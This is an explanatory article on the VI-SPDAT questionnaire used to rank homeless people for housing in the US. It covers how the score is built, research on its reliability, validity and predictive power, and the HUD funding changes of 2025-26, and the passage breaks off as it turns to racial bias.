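# Vulnerability scores in homeless housing allocation, and what they teach about triage by language models

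## How do US communities decide who is offered housing first?

American communities assess homeless people, rank them and refer them to housing through a shared system called coordinated entry. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires one in each of the country's roughly 400 Continuums of Care (CoCs), the regional bodies that plan homeless services and receive federal funds for them. Since 2013 many CoCs have based their ranking on a short questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). An interviewer asks a homeless person questions such as where they sleep, how often they have gone to hospital, whether they owe money and whether drinking has made them lose a home, then adds up points. People with more points generally come earlier in the queue and qualify for longer-lasting help.

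OrgCode Consulting, the firm that owns the tool, has since withdrawn it. Several studies have found that white people tend to score higher on it than people of colour. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has built a statistical model on county records to do the ranking instead. A large language model (LLM) could do the same job from a written case file. The questionnaire is a good starting point for judging both the county's model and an LLM, because its whole scoring rule fits on a few pages and anyone can check it.

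### More people than homes

HUD estimates that nearly 750,000 people were homeless in the United States in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump's shift from 'Housing First' causing upheaval for homelessness programs* (2026). That was slightly fewer than in 2024 and 31% more than in 2019. About a quarter were chronically homeless, meaning they had a disability and had been homeless for at least a year, in one stretch or in repeated episodes.

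Coordinated entry mostly rations two kinds of help. Permanent supportive housing (PSH) is subsidised housing with support services and no time limit, for people with disabilities and families with a disabled member. Rapid re-housing (RRH) is rent assistance for up to 24 months with light support, usually a meeting with a case manager at least once a month. The federal government counts RRH as permanent housing because the tenant may stay in the same unit after the assistance ends, as the Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026) explains. But the tenant may not be able to pay the rent at that point, so it can matter a great deal which of the two a person gets.

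The country has 750,000 homeless people and about 408,000 PSH beds, of which 173,000 are for chronically homeless people and 235,000 are for other groups, including veterans. Most of these beds already have tenants, whom HUD does not count as homeless. In a given month, a CoC can offer only the beds that fall vacant and any that are newly built or leased. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2026), an advocacy group, reports that HUD's data show permanent housing units for 9.5% of the people who need them.

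### From interview to offer

Federal regulation requires each Continuum of Care to operate a centralised or coordinated assessment system that provides an initial, comprehensive assessment of each household's needs. Each must also write and consistently follow standards that cover how staff judge eligibility and how they prioritise eligible households for shelter, transitional housing, rapid re-housing and permanent supportive housing. NCCEH, a homelessness coalition in North Carolina, describes the regulation this way for local agencies. HUD issued further requirements for the system in a 2017 notice, CPD-17-01. For permanent supportive housing, a since-withdrawn notice (HUD, 2016) called for a standardised assessment tool and a single prioritised list.

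Communities decide the rest, so the details vary, but *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a common path. A person first reaches the system through a local agency or a telephone hotline. A caseworker or volunteer then conducts the vulnerability interview in a shelter, at a drop-in centre, on the street or by phone. Some CoCs do this at the very first contact, although OrgCode, in its guidance for the 2020 version, advised trying other ways of resolving the crisis first and waiting until at least the third street encounter, or 10 to 14 days into a first shelter stay.

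The interviewer's agency enters the answers in the Homeless Management Information System (HMIS), the local database of clients, assessments and services. Case managers then review the answers there. People whose scores suggest a housing programme go on a waiting list, and people with low scores get a referral to support services only. A person's place on the list depends largely on their assessed vulnerability, but staff may also consider circumstances the questionnaire leaves out. Many communities do this in case conferencing, a meeting where staff discuss clients and may depart from the score order.

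When a unit comes free, the housing programme fills it from the list. In Austin, Texas, both PSH and RRH programmes fill their openings from one community queue, according to Austin ECHO's *Coordinated Entry Written Standards* (2022), although Austin ranks people with its own index. If the outreach worker cannot find the person, or the person is not ready to move in, HUD's current guidance lets the CoC refer the next household on the list so that the unit does not stand empty indefinitely.

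The score's influence on who gets housing is less clear in practice than the procedure suggests. Petry and colleagues found that placements of single adults in 16 communities between 2015 and 2018 appeared to follow the tool's scoring guidelines. But they also cite a study of Travis County, Texas (the county around Austin), that found no association between people's scores and whether they got housing or what type they got. In San Diego County, people with moderate and high scores were more likely to establish eligibility for permanent housing, yet veterans did so faster and more often than non-veterans at any score. Some places also appear to have moved the cut-offs to match the housing they had.

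### Where the questionnaire came from

The tool began as a way to estimate who was likely to die. The risk criteria for the Vulnerability Index came from 1990s research on patients of Boston Health Care for the Homeless, a medical programme. They were age, hospital admissions and emergency visits, HIV/AIDS, liver or kidney disease, a history of frostbite, immersion foot or hypothermia, and mental illness or addiction together with a chronic medical condition. Common Ground, a housing organisation, created and popularised the index. The 100,000 Homes Campaign, led by the non-profit Community Solutions, then used it in a national effort between 2010 and 2014 to house 100,000 vulnerable and chronically homeless people.

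The Vulnerability Index could identify a person at risk of early death but could not recommend a type of housing. OrgCode had a tool for that, the Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (SPDAT), a longer assessment in which a trained worker rates the client and looks for evidence to support the client's answers. OrgCode also had a short "prescreen" to use before the SPDAT. In the summer of 2013 the two organisations combined the prescreen with the index to make version 1 of the VI-SPDAT. A list of medical risk factors from the Boston research on mortality thus became part of a formula for choosing between two housing programmes, a choice the research had not addressed.

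Version 2 followed in 2015, after more than 60 communities sent comments. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), which contains the form and a short account of its development, reports that the interview takes less than seven minutes. The developers removed the items that relied on the interviewer's observation, so staff could use the same form by telephone. They also reworked the questions on health, addiction and mental illness, and added one on trauma.

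To develop version 3 of the VI-SPDAT, OrgCode surveyed users in 2018, received 178 responses, and then tested a draft on 798 homeless people in ten American and Canadian communities. In 2015 the developers had said their survey could "quickly determine whether a client has high, moderate, or low acuity", meaning depth of need. OrgCode Consulting's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) instead states that the VI-SPDAT "does not determine acuity" and should not decide what type of housing a household gets.

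The developers of the VI-SPDAT always meant it as a first screen. People who scored high were supposed to get a full SPDAT from a trained assessor. Petry and colleagues observe that this distinction blurred or disappeared in practice, as a number of communities seemed to rank people by the short score itself. These communities probably lacked the staff to do the full assessment, since the short tool was made for such places.

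More than one in four US CoCs reported using the VI-SPDAT in 2015, and Petry and colleagues think the true share was higher, because reporting was voluntary. The developers' partial list of users included Los Angeles, New York City, Chicago and Miami, and the whole of Michigan, Maine, Arizona and New Mexico. The form is free and needs no permission, so the developers did not know of every user, as they admitted.

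The questionnaire spread partly because it was free and required no training, whereas only people with paid OrgCode training could use the full SPDAT. Timing also helped, because HUD was signalling that communities would need some tool for prioritising just as the 100,000 Homes Campaign was distributing this one. The developers advertised it as meeting the federal requirement. No rule required a CoC to choose it, but according to Petry and colleagues, it was the only tool that HUD cited by name for coordinated assessment. The form also fitted into the databases that agencies already kept. In the Santa Clara County edition of OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), hosted by the HMIS vendor Bitfocus, the interviewer tells clients that their answers will go into HMIS with the rest of their intake information.

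### How version 2 turns answers into points

The version 2 form for single adults has 27 numbered questions, or 34 counting the lettered parts separately. Nearly all are answered with a yes, a no or a number. Before the questions start, the interviewer notes the person's age, and anyone aged 60 or over gets one point. The questions fall into four domains.

The first domain, history of housing and homelessness, is worth up to two points. A person gets one point for usually sleeping somewhere other than a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven (a small, low-demand shelter). A second point is for being homeless continuously for a year or more, or four or more times in three years.

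Risks, the second domain, is worth four:

- Emergency service use: four or more contacts in six months, adding together emergency-room visits, ambulance rides, hospital admissions, crisis services, conversations with police and spells in a cell.
- Risk of harm: an attack since becoming homeless, or a threat or attempt in the last year to harm oneself or someone else.
- Legal issues that could lead to jail or fines, or make renting harder.
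- Risk of exploitation: someone forces or tricks the person into things, or the person does risky things such as sharing needles or exchanging sex for money.

Socialization and daily functioning also carries four points. A person gets one for money management if they owe money or have no income, one if they have no planned activities that make them happy and fulfilled, one if they cannot look after basic needs such as washing and eating, and one if their homelessness resulted in some way from a broken or abusive relationship or from family or friends.

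The fourth domain, wellness, is the largest, with six points. A person gets one point each for problems with physical health, substance use and mental health, and another for having all three, listed on the form as tri-morbidity. Of the last two points, one is for misusing, selling or not taking medication, and the other is for a current period of homelessness that began with abuse or other trauma.

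Published sources disagree about the maximum score. Petry and colleagues give the range as 0 to 16, which counts only the four domains (2 + 4 + 4 + 6). The maximum is 17, as printed in the form's summary box, because the grand total also includes a point for age, listed outside the domains under "pre-survey".

A total score of 0 to 3 leads to a recommendation of no housing intervention, 4 to 7 to an assessment for RRH, and 8 or more to an assessment for PSH.

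In symbols, the score is

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆ + (p × s × m)

where each x is 1 if the person meets that condition and 0 if not, and p, s and m are the three of those xs that stand for physical health, substance use and mental health. Every condition has the same weight, so sixteen months on the street adds as much as a lack of fulfilling activities. Most conditions are also satisfied by a single answer. Six questions feed the physical health point, and a person who says yes to one of them scores the same as a person who says yes to five. The product at the end works the other way: someone who already has two of the three wellness conditions gains two points from the third.

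The person may refuse any question. A refusal generally adds no points, because points usually depend on a stated yes, no or number. A guarded person will therefore tend to score lower than an open one in the same circumstances. The first question differs in that it gives a point for any answer "other than" the three types of shelter, and "refused" is one of the listed answers.

An invented client shows the arithmetic. Walter is 58, does casual work and sleeps in a park.

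| Question | Walter's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 0 |
| 1. Where he sleeps most often | Outdoors | 1 |
| 2–3. Time since stable housing; times homeless in three years | 14 months; once | 1 |
| 4. Emergency service use in six months | Two emergency-room visits and one ambulance ride, so 3 contacts | 0 |
| 5–6. Attacked; threatened or tried to harm himself or others | No; no | 0 |
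| 7. Legal issues | Yes, an unpaid fine | 1 |
| 8–9. Forced or tricked into things; risky activities | No; no | 0 |
| 10–11. Owes money; has any income | Yes, to a former landlord; yes | 1 |
| 12. Planned activities that make him happy | No | 1 |
| 13. Able to take care of basic needs | Yes | 0 |
| 14. Homeless because of a relationship, family or friends | No | 0 |
| 15–20. Physical health | Yes to a chronic heart condition, no to the others | 1 |
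| 21–22. Drinking or drugs have cost him housing, or will make it hard to keep | No; no | 0 |
| 23–24. Mental health, head injury, learning disability | No to all | 0 |
| Tri-morbidity | One of the three conditions | 0 |
| 25–26. Medication not taken; misused or sold | Yes, he has stopped his heart tablets; no | 1 |
| 27. Homeless because of abuse or trauma | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

Walter's total of 7 puts him at the top of the middle band, so the form recommends an assessment for RRH. Suppose he then remembers that a police officer once told him to move along from a bench. This counts as a conversation with police under question 4, so his emergency contacts go from three to four and he gets the point for emergency service use. His total becomes 8, and the form recommends an assessment for PSH. If he had remembered a kidney complaint instead, his total would have stayed at 7, because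 he already had the physical health point.

The contact count can also count one illness several times. A person who rides in an ambulance to the emergency room and then stays overnight as an inpatient has three contacts. Cases like Walter's came up early. The *VI-SPDAT Manual* (Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting, 2014), written for version 1, includes a question about people who are borderline between two types of housing in its list of common questions.

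Anyone with Walter's answers and a copy of the form, whether a supervisor, a lawyer or Walter himself, can recompute his score and get the same number. They can also identify the answer that put him over the threshold. Recomputing the score catches addition errors and misapplied rules, but it cannot establish whether Walter really had four contacts, or whether a man with 8 points needs PSH more than a man with 7.

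OrgCode kept the same cut-offs in version 3, with softer wording, but changed the scoring considerably. For a score of 8 or more, OrgCode Consulting's *Vulnerability Index* (2020) recommends assessing the person for high-intensity supports over a longer time, "perhaps even permanently". The maximum score under the version 3 form's rules is 15. Age, pregnancy, and physical and mental health now share a single point, partly to meet concerns under fair housing law about ranking people by specific conditions. New questions cover evictions, convictions, gambling and hoarding. A 65-year-old with heart disease, a psychiatric disorder and an addiction gets five points from those facts in version 2 and at most two in version 3. OrgCode told communities that they need not re-interview people who already had a version 2 score, so two people on the same waiting list could have scores from different formulas.

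### Terms used in testing a score

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same person give the same score. If two interviewers assess Walter in the same week and one scores him 7 and the other 11, the tool has a reliability problem, even if both added the points correctly.

*Validity* is how well a score measures what its users think it measures. *Predictive validity* is narrower and refers to how well the score predicts a particular outcome, such as death, hospital admission or a return to homelessness. A score can be reliable but have little validity. For example, a person's shoe size can be measured consistently, but it is a poor measure of their vulnerability.

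*AUC*, short for area under the curve, measures predictive validity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A score with an AUC of 0.7 ranks about seven in ten such pairs correctly.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical. A common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of people in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four people make six pairs, so if two caseworkers agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

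### The federal funding changes of 2025 and 2026

Since November 2025, HUD has tried to change which kinds of help federal money pays for, and it has dropped its order of priority for permanent supportive housing (PSH). HUD says that "housing first", the policy of offering a stable home without requiring treatment beforehand, has failed at the expense of homeless people and taxpayers.

The money reaches communities through an annual competition. Until 2024, a CoC could put roughly 90% of the cost of renewing its existing grants in a protected first tier. On 13 November 2025, HUD issued a notice that cut this share to 30%. HUD took the notice down on 8 December, according to *CoC FY25 NOFO Removed from HUD Website* (2025) by NAHRO, which represents housing and redevelopment officials. A federal court later struck the notice down. Congress then told HUD to renew the 2025 grants without a competition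 and, for 2026, required that the first tier cover at least 60%.

HUD's next notice, on 1 June 2026, matched that floor exactly. Of the $4.04 billion on offer, it set aside $1.3 billion for new projects, with priority for transitional housing (stays of up to 24 months) and for services without housing. HUD had funded no new transitional housing since 2012. The National Alliance to End Homelessness's *FY2026 Continuum of Care Competition NOFO Information* (2026) forecasts that at least 97,000 people in permanent housing would probably lose their homes as a result. The Alliance later became one of the plaintiffs against HUD.

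A federal district court in Rhode Island struck down the 2026 notice on 7 August. An appeals court suspended that order on 16 September, and HUD reopened the competition with a deadline of 30 September, according to *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program* (2026) by NACo, which represents county governments. On 20 November the district court ruled against HUD again. The ruling bars HUD from going ahead with the funding changes or tying the money to compliance with the president's executive orders, according to the National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit Blocking Trump Administration's Latest Attempt* (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as striking down "key changes" in the notice. Both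 accounts come from the winning side. The November ruling came eleven days before HUD had planned to announce the awards, and it was the latest as of early December 2026.

On 21 November 2025, HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled the 2014 and 2016 notices that set the order in which communities should serve eligible households in permanent supportive housing (PSH). HUD explained the consequences in June 2026, in guidance circulated by San Diego's Continuum of Care, the Regional Task Force on Homelessness, as *New HUD Guidance* (2026). PSH no longer has to go only to chronically homeless people, though projects on earlier grants must keep to the terms of those grants. A tenant household must still include someone with a disability. HUD encourages communities to set other priorities to suit local needs, within civil rights law.

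CoCs must still use coordinated entry to assess people and rank them by written standards. In the same guidance, HUD states that its 2017 notice on the system "remains effective", and HUD's *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* (2026) still requires applicants to comply with the regulation that imposes this duty. But HUD no longer prescribes who comes first for PSH, so each community has more room to decide what counts as need.

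## Does a VI-SPDAT score measure need accurately?

In November 2014, HUD and the National Alliance to End Homelessness convened a panel of experts to discuss the tools communities were using to allocate help, including the VI-SPDAT. According to HUD (2015), a strong tool would be reliable, valid and predictive. The panel called the existing tools "evidence informed" but thought the evidence was limited because the tools were still new.

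Psychologists normally run such checks on a questionnaire before anyone relies on it. But independent researchers did most of the checks on the VI-SPDAT, after it had spread across the country. Vox (2024) describes the survey as an attempt to put a person's risk of severe outcomes, such as a mental health crisis, into a single number. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so researchers have compared repeat interviews, checked scores against established health questionnaires, and looked at what happened to people afterwards.

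### Repeat interviews

Brown and colleagues published the first peer-reviewed test of the VI-SPDAT, *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index*, in 2018. They used HMIS records on 1,495 single adults in one Midwestern county who took version 1 of the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. Some took it twice, up to three months apart, and 89% of them got a different score the second time, according to the researchers' summary on Homeless Hub, *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018).

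The meaning of the 89% is not entirely clear. Salim (2021), in *Examining the Reliability and Validity of the Second Version*, reads it as applying only to the four items on which interviewers recorded their own impression of the client. Version 2 dropped those items. Brown and colleagues suggested causes for the instability including untrained interviewers, clients uncomfortable with questions about drugs or crime, and staff who misreported answers to help a client get housed.

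A much larger study in *Housing Policy Debate* covered 28,825 people in Utah who took at least one of the four SPDAT tools (a short and a long one for single adults, and the same for families) between August 2014 and October 2022. According to a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), two assessments by the same worker agreed better than two by different workers for all four tools. Agreement also fell with time, most of all when six months to a year separated the assessments. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, reports the same pattern, but used the same state database for the same years, so this adds little independent confirmation.

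The researchers think people speak more openly to a worker they know. That may be right, but a worker who remembers the last interview will also tend to repeat its mistakes, so closer agreement between scores doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate. Under either explanation, a client's place in the queue depends partly on who conducts the interview.

Part of the decline over time reflects real changes in people's lives. A person who has spent a winter outdoors may well be sicker in spring, and the question about emergency services covers only the last six months, so a correct answer in January can be out of date by August. NLIHC notes that communities commonly reassess people once a year. By then, the old score is a poor guide for someone still on a waiting list, whether it was wrong at the start or became wrong later.

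The Utah study also examined internal consistency, or how well the answers within an interview go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score on one item tend to score on the others too. Overall consistency was good for the full SPDAT but poor for the VI-SPDAT. Salim got a better result for version 2, an alpha of 0.795, from 204 chronically homeless adults in Charlotte, North Carolina. The alphas for separate domains were lower, ranging from 0.73 for risks to 0.28 for socialization and daily functioning, and the alpha for housing history was negative.

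The negative figure need not indicate a flaw in the form. Someone who has been homeless for seven years without a break has had only one episode, while someone with five episodes has had homes in between, so a person who meets one criterion is less likely to meet the other. The form sensibly gives one point for either.

Low internal consistency is weaker evidence against the VI-SPDAT than disagreement between interviews, because the tool counts separate problems that need not occur together. Someone with heart disease, for example, may not be in debt. Random errors tend to cancel out in the full SPDAT because it is longer and has a wider range of scores, an advantage that has little to do with its assessors' training.

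Disagreement between interviews is harder to excuse and may be avoidable. DESC, a Seattle homelessness organisation, reports that the Washington Institute for Mental Health Research and Training found that scores on DESC's own Vulnerability Assessment Tool agreed strongly over time and between raters.

### An error of one or two points at the cut-off

A standard formula converts reliability into points on the scale:

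error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of people's scores from the average. The error is the typical distance between a person's score in one interview and their "true" score, the average they would get over many interviews. In Salim's Charlotte sample, the SD was 3.39 and alpha was 0.795, so the error was 3.39 × √(1 − 0.795), or about 1.5 points.

The error in everyday use is probably larger, because alpha leaves out differences between interviewers and between days. The last column below therefore assumes a lower reliability of 0.6, an illustrative figure not taken from a study. With the same SD, this gives an error of 2.1 points. The percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve and that scores are rounded to whole points.

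| True score | Chance of a recorded score of 7 or less, reliability 0.795 | Same, reliability 0.6 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37% | 41% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 5% | 12% |
| 11 | 1% | 5% |

So a person whose true score is 9, who should get an assessment for PSH, has between a one-in-six and a one-in-four chance of scoring in the RRH band. Scores can also be too high. With the Charlotte figures, a person whose true score is 6 has a 16% chance of scoring 8 or more.

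The same arithmetic helps to interpret the 89% from the Midwest. With the Charlotte figures, about 82% of people would get a different total at a second interview even if nothing in their lives had changed, because two interviews rarely produce the same total on a scale with eighteen possible values. Most of these differences would be only a point or two. They matter more when they move someone across the PSH cut-off, which on the same assumptions would happen to about one in six people, or nearly one in four if reliability is 0.6.

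Crossing that line had large consequences in the 16 communities that Petry and colleagues studied. Among people who left homelessness, 2% of those with a score of 7 went into PSH, compared with 43% of those with a score of 8. A quarter of the 11,036 adults in the study had one of these two scores.

### Comparison with established health measures

Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested whether VI-SPDAT scores are roughly right on average, even if they are unsteady. They compared the scores of 197 chronically homeless adults in North Carolina with the same people's answers to established questionnaires about post-traumatic stress, physical health, mental health and substance use. Petry and colleagues report that the correlations were weak, which matched service providers' view that the tool did not adequately capture their clients' vulnerabilities.

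Salim tested version 2 specifically, using data from Thomas's Charlotte project, so the two samples probably overlap. About 64 people had answered the health questionnaires within four weeks of their VI-SPDAT. Their total VI-SPDAT scores had a correlation of 0.42 with symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 0.34 with psychiatric symptoms in general. The correlation with self-rated mental health was −0.27, which is in the expected direction because a higher value on that questionnaire means better health. The correlation with physical health was practically zero, at 0.05.

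The last figure is surprising for a tool that grew out of research into which homeless patients die. The scoring rule may partly explain it, because a very sick person who is otherwise coping gets only one point for physical health.

Another reason may be that people leave things out. According to Salim, King's (2018) dissertation on Travis County compared version 1 answers with medical records and found that people often failed to report medical conditions but rarely reported ones they did not have. In the Midwestern data, too, people with a health condition tended to score as less vulnerable on the rest of the tool.

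These correlations come from only 63 people, so a measured value of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. Everyone in the sample was chronically homeless, which probably lowers the correlations compared with a more mixed group. Vulnerability is also broader than what any one of these questionnaires measures, so even a good score would not match any of them closely. But *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat* (Fackler and Cronley, 2025), a systematic review of nine studies, found the same weak correlations with physical health, mental health, trauma and quality of life, and concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity.

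### Returns to homelessness

A score that matches other questionnaires poorly might still predict what happens to people. Researchers have most often tested whether it predicts who returns to homeless services after getting housing.

Brown and colleagues found that people in the Midwestern county with higher scores came back somewhat more often over two years, but the difference was not statistically significant. The type of housing a person got predicted their return better than their score did. The researchers concluded that "score-based recommendations on the VI-SPDAT are likely arbitrary".

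Petry and colleagues did find a significant association between higher scores and returning to local services. They followed adults who had left homelessness for permanent supportive housing, rapid re-housing, a relative's home or private housing without assistance, and counted those who returned within 365 days. Of the people who scored 4 to 7, 15% returned, compared with 33% of those who scored 8 or more. After adjusting for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year, each extra point was associated with 19% higher odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning).

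The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The association is fairly weak, but in a sample of 11,036 people even a weak association is statistically significant. Petry and colleagues did not report an AUC, but the counts they published for each score give an AUC of about 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers also excluded 868 people who had died and 880 who were in jail or prison, because those outcomes needed separate study. That is reasonable for a paper about returns to homelessness, but it means that the largest study of the VI-SPDAT did not test whether its scores predict death, as its predecessor's were designed to do. HMIS records only local returns, so the study counted people who became homeless again in another region as successes. OrgCode supplied the data on condition that the communities stayed anonymous.

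The study's most quoted result concerns people who scored high enough for PSH but got RRH instead. Petry and colleagues report in their abstract that these people returned at three times the rate of high scorers in PSH. That ratio holds at scores of 8 and 9. Among everyone who scored 8 or more, 56.2% of those in RRH returned, compared with 28.9% of those in PSH, which is closer to double. The comparison at 8 and 9 is fairer, because nearly all the high scorers in RRH had an 8 or a 9, while three-quarters of those in PSH had a 10 or more.

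| Score | Share who went to PSH | Returned from PSH | Returned from RRH | Returned, all destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2% | 24.1% | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 43% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| 9 | 75% | 22.5% | 65.3% | 33.0% |
| 10 | 95% | 26.7% | 90.9% | 29.0% |

As Petry and colleagues acknowledge, the study cannot show that PSH prevents two out of three returns among people who scored 8 or 9, because nobody assigned people to the two programmes at random. Staff had discretion over placements and may have acted on things the questionnaire did not record. The 16 communities may also have differed. A community with very little PSH would place more of its high scorers in RRH, and if its rents were also high, more of them would lose their homes for reasons unrelated to the programme.

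The figures suggest that something of this kind was going on. Among people in RRH, the rate of return more than tripled between a score of 7 and a score of 8. Among people who had found private housing without assistance, it rose from 15% to 51% at the same point. Real need is unlikely to jump so sharply at exactly the score where the form switches its recommendation. More likely, people just above the line who did not get PSH differed in some other way from people just below it, or agencies recorded them differently.

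Petry and colleagues cite several randomised trials in which elements of PSH reduced homelessness, so the direction of the effect is plausible even if its size is uncertain. The Utah records suggest the same effect. Rehn, who also found signs of item bias by race, reports that people who got no housing voucher were back in a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for people in RRH and 1,522 for people in PSH. The risk of a return to shelter was 65% lower for people in RRH and 72% lower for people in PSH. Again, people were not randomly assigned, and someone who never found a home was still homeless, rather than returning to homelessness, when they next checked in to a shelter.

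### Housing changes the outcome

Even with perfect records, judging the score by who comes back would be misleading, because the score affects who gets PSH and PSH affects who comes back. If every high scorer got PSH and PSH prevented every return, no high scorer would come back, and the score would appear to have been wrong about them even if it had picked out exactly the right people.

The table above shows a milder version of this. Between scores of 8 and 10, the rate of return rises in PSH and rises steeply in RRH. But in the last column, which covers all destinations, it falls from 34.7% to 29.0%, because 95% of people who scored 10 got PSH, compared with 43% of those who scored 8. Anyone who saw only that column would think that people who scored 10 were at less risk than people who scored 8.

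One remedy is to compare people who got the same kind of housing. Petry and colleagues also did this and found a stronger association between score and return within each of the four destinations than in the whole sample. In RRH, each extra point multiplied the odds of returning by about 2.6, and the published counts give an AUC of about 0.75. That is much better than 0.58, though a good part of the improvement comes from the suspicious jump at the cut-off. In PSH, the AUC is about 0.59. The VI-SPDAT may therefore predict how people fare with light support better than the overall figures suggest.

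Researchers can also look at people who got no lasting housing, since their outcomes come closest to showing what would have happened without it. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) matches each person's VI-SPDAT score in Los Angeles data to their later HMIS enrolments, and counts emergency shelter and street outreach, together 53% of all enrolments, as no treatment. But the people left without housing are not a random group either. Under a system that follows the score, most of them have low scores, and the few high scorers may be people outreach workers could not find again. A later Los Angeles project avoided some of these difficulties by testing the questionnaire against county records.

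### Risk and benefit

Even if the score measured each person's risk exactly, the person with the highest score would not necessarily be the one who should get the next home, because risk and benefit are different quantities. If r₀ is a person's chance of a bad outcome without the home and r₁ is their chance with it, their risk is r₀ and their benefit is r₀ − r₁.

Two invented applicants, Ruth and Carl, need the same vacant flat. Ruth has a 90% chance of being homeless a year from now if she does not get it and a 70% chance if she does, perhaps because she needs nursing care that the building does not provide. Carl's chances are 60% and 10%. Ruth is at greater risk, but the flat lowers her chance of homelessness by 20 percentage points and Carl's by 50. Over many such choices, giving the flats to people like Carl would leave fewer people homeless.

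Kube and colleagues, in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery* (2023), try to estimate this difference directly. They use administrative records of which households received prevention help, shelter, short-term housing or supportive housing, and which came back within two years. A machine-learning model then estimates which of these services would be most likely to prevent each household's return. This is a counterfactual method, meaning it predicts what would have happened under services the household did not get. It learns those predictions from other households that did get them, so it carries the same risk as the comparison between PSH and RRH. If staff chose services for reasons missing from the records, a service's apparent effect may really come from the kind of people who received it.

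We don't know how far risk and benefit diverge in practice. In Petry and colleagues' data, the gap in returns between RRH and PSH widens from 33 percentage points at a score of 8 to 43 at 9 and 64 at 10, although only 44 people with a 10 were in RRH. If those gaps were causal, people with higher scores in this range would also gain more from PSH, and ranking by score would do reasonably well at identifying both risk and benefit. But of the 230 people with a score of 14, all of whom went into PSH, 59% came back within a year. Some of them may, like Ruth, need more than PSH offers.

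Better estimates would not settle who should be housed first. A community that ranks people by benefit will pass over Ruth, and many people would find that wrong because she is worse off. The ranking also depends on which harm the community is trying to prevent. A flat that hardly changes Ruth's chance of returning to a shelter might greatly improve her chance of surviving the winter. Shinn and Richard (2022), in an opinion piece in the *American Journal of Public Health*, drew attention to such trade-offs, for example between homeless infants and homeless elderly people.

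Fackler and Cronley go further and ask whether vulnerability assessments are useful for allocating housing at all, and whether the effort would be better spent campaigning for more housing. More housing would make the ranking matter less. But while vacancies are scarce, a community that drops the score has to choose who gets housed by some other rule, even if that rule is first come, first served.

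### The developer's reply

OrgCode responded to its critics in early 2021, shortly after announcing that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. It said the tool "was never designed to be an assessment tool" but was meant for triage, with a fuller assessment to follow. OrgCode pointed out that the name contains the words "decision assistance", and argued that researchers had studied communities that treated the score as the decision and had then blamed the tool. It also complained that critics often presented their findings as universal without saying which version they had tested.

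The complaint about versions has some merit. The Midwestern study tested version 1, Salim and Petry and colleagues tested version 2, and none of them tested version 3. The argument about a fuller assessment also has some merit. OrgCode's *Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (SPDAT)* (2020) explains that the full SPDAT does not rely only on what the client says, and in Utah the full SPDAT was more consistent than the VI-SPDAT.

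The developers' 2014 manual makes it harder to claim that communities misused the VI-SPDAT. Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting recommend using it with the longer SPDAT, and compare it to the triage station in a hospital emergency department. But they also allow communities to start with the VI-SPDAT alone and refer clients "directly to different housing interventions based on their VI-SPDAT scores", though they warn that this is less precise. For borderline scores, they advise a fuller assessment and tell communities not to leave the choice to case managers' discretion, since that would undermine a standardised process. A busy agency without trained SPDAT assessors could follow this manual and end up assigning housing by VI-SPDAT score alone.

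Many places did use it to decide or to rank. In Los Angeles, it was for years the most widely used tool for prioritising homeless people for services, according to *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*, from a project to redesign the city's triage tools. In Perth, Australia, a score above 9 made a person eligible for a housing project called 50 Lives. *Tackling Health Disparities for People Who Are Homeless?*, a paper on three of the city's homeless patients, describes the VI-SPDAT as "a validated tool". OrgCode accepts part of the responsibility, saying that it should have insisted on training and that letting anyone download the form was "potentially a mistake".

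Even if every community had used the tool exactly as its developers wished, the score would still decide who gets the fuller assessment. A trained worker can discover and correct a score that is too high during that assessment, but someone who scores too low may never get one. Based on the Charlotte figures, a person whose true score is 5 has about a one in six chance of scoring 3 or below, where the form recommends no housing assessment.

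## Is the VI-SPDAT biased by race?

Random errors in a score help some people and hurt others, whatever their race. An error that usually goes the same way for one group is worse, because its members keep losing places in the queue and repeat interviews do not even it out. People who call the VI-SPDAT racially biased may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- White people score higher on average. Comparing scores by race is enough to show this.
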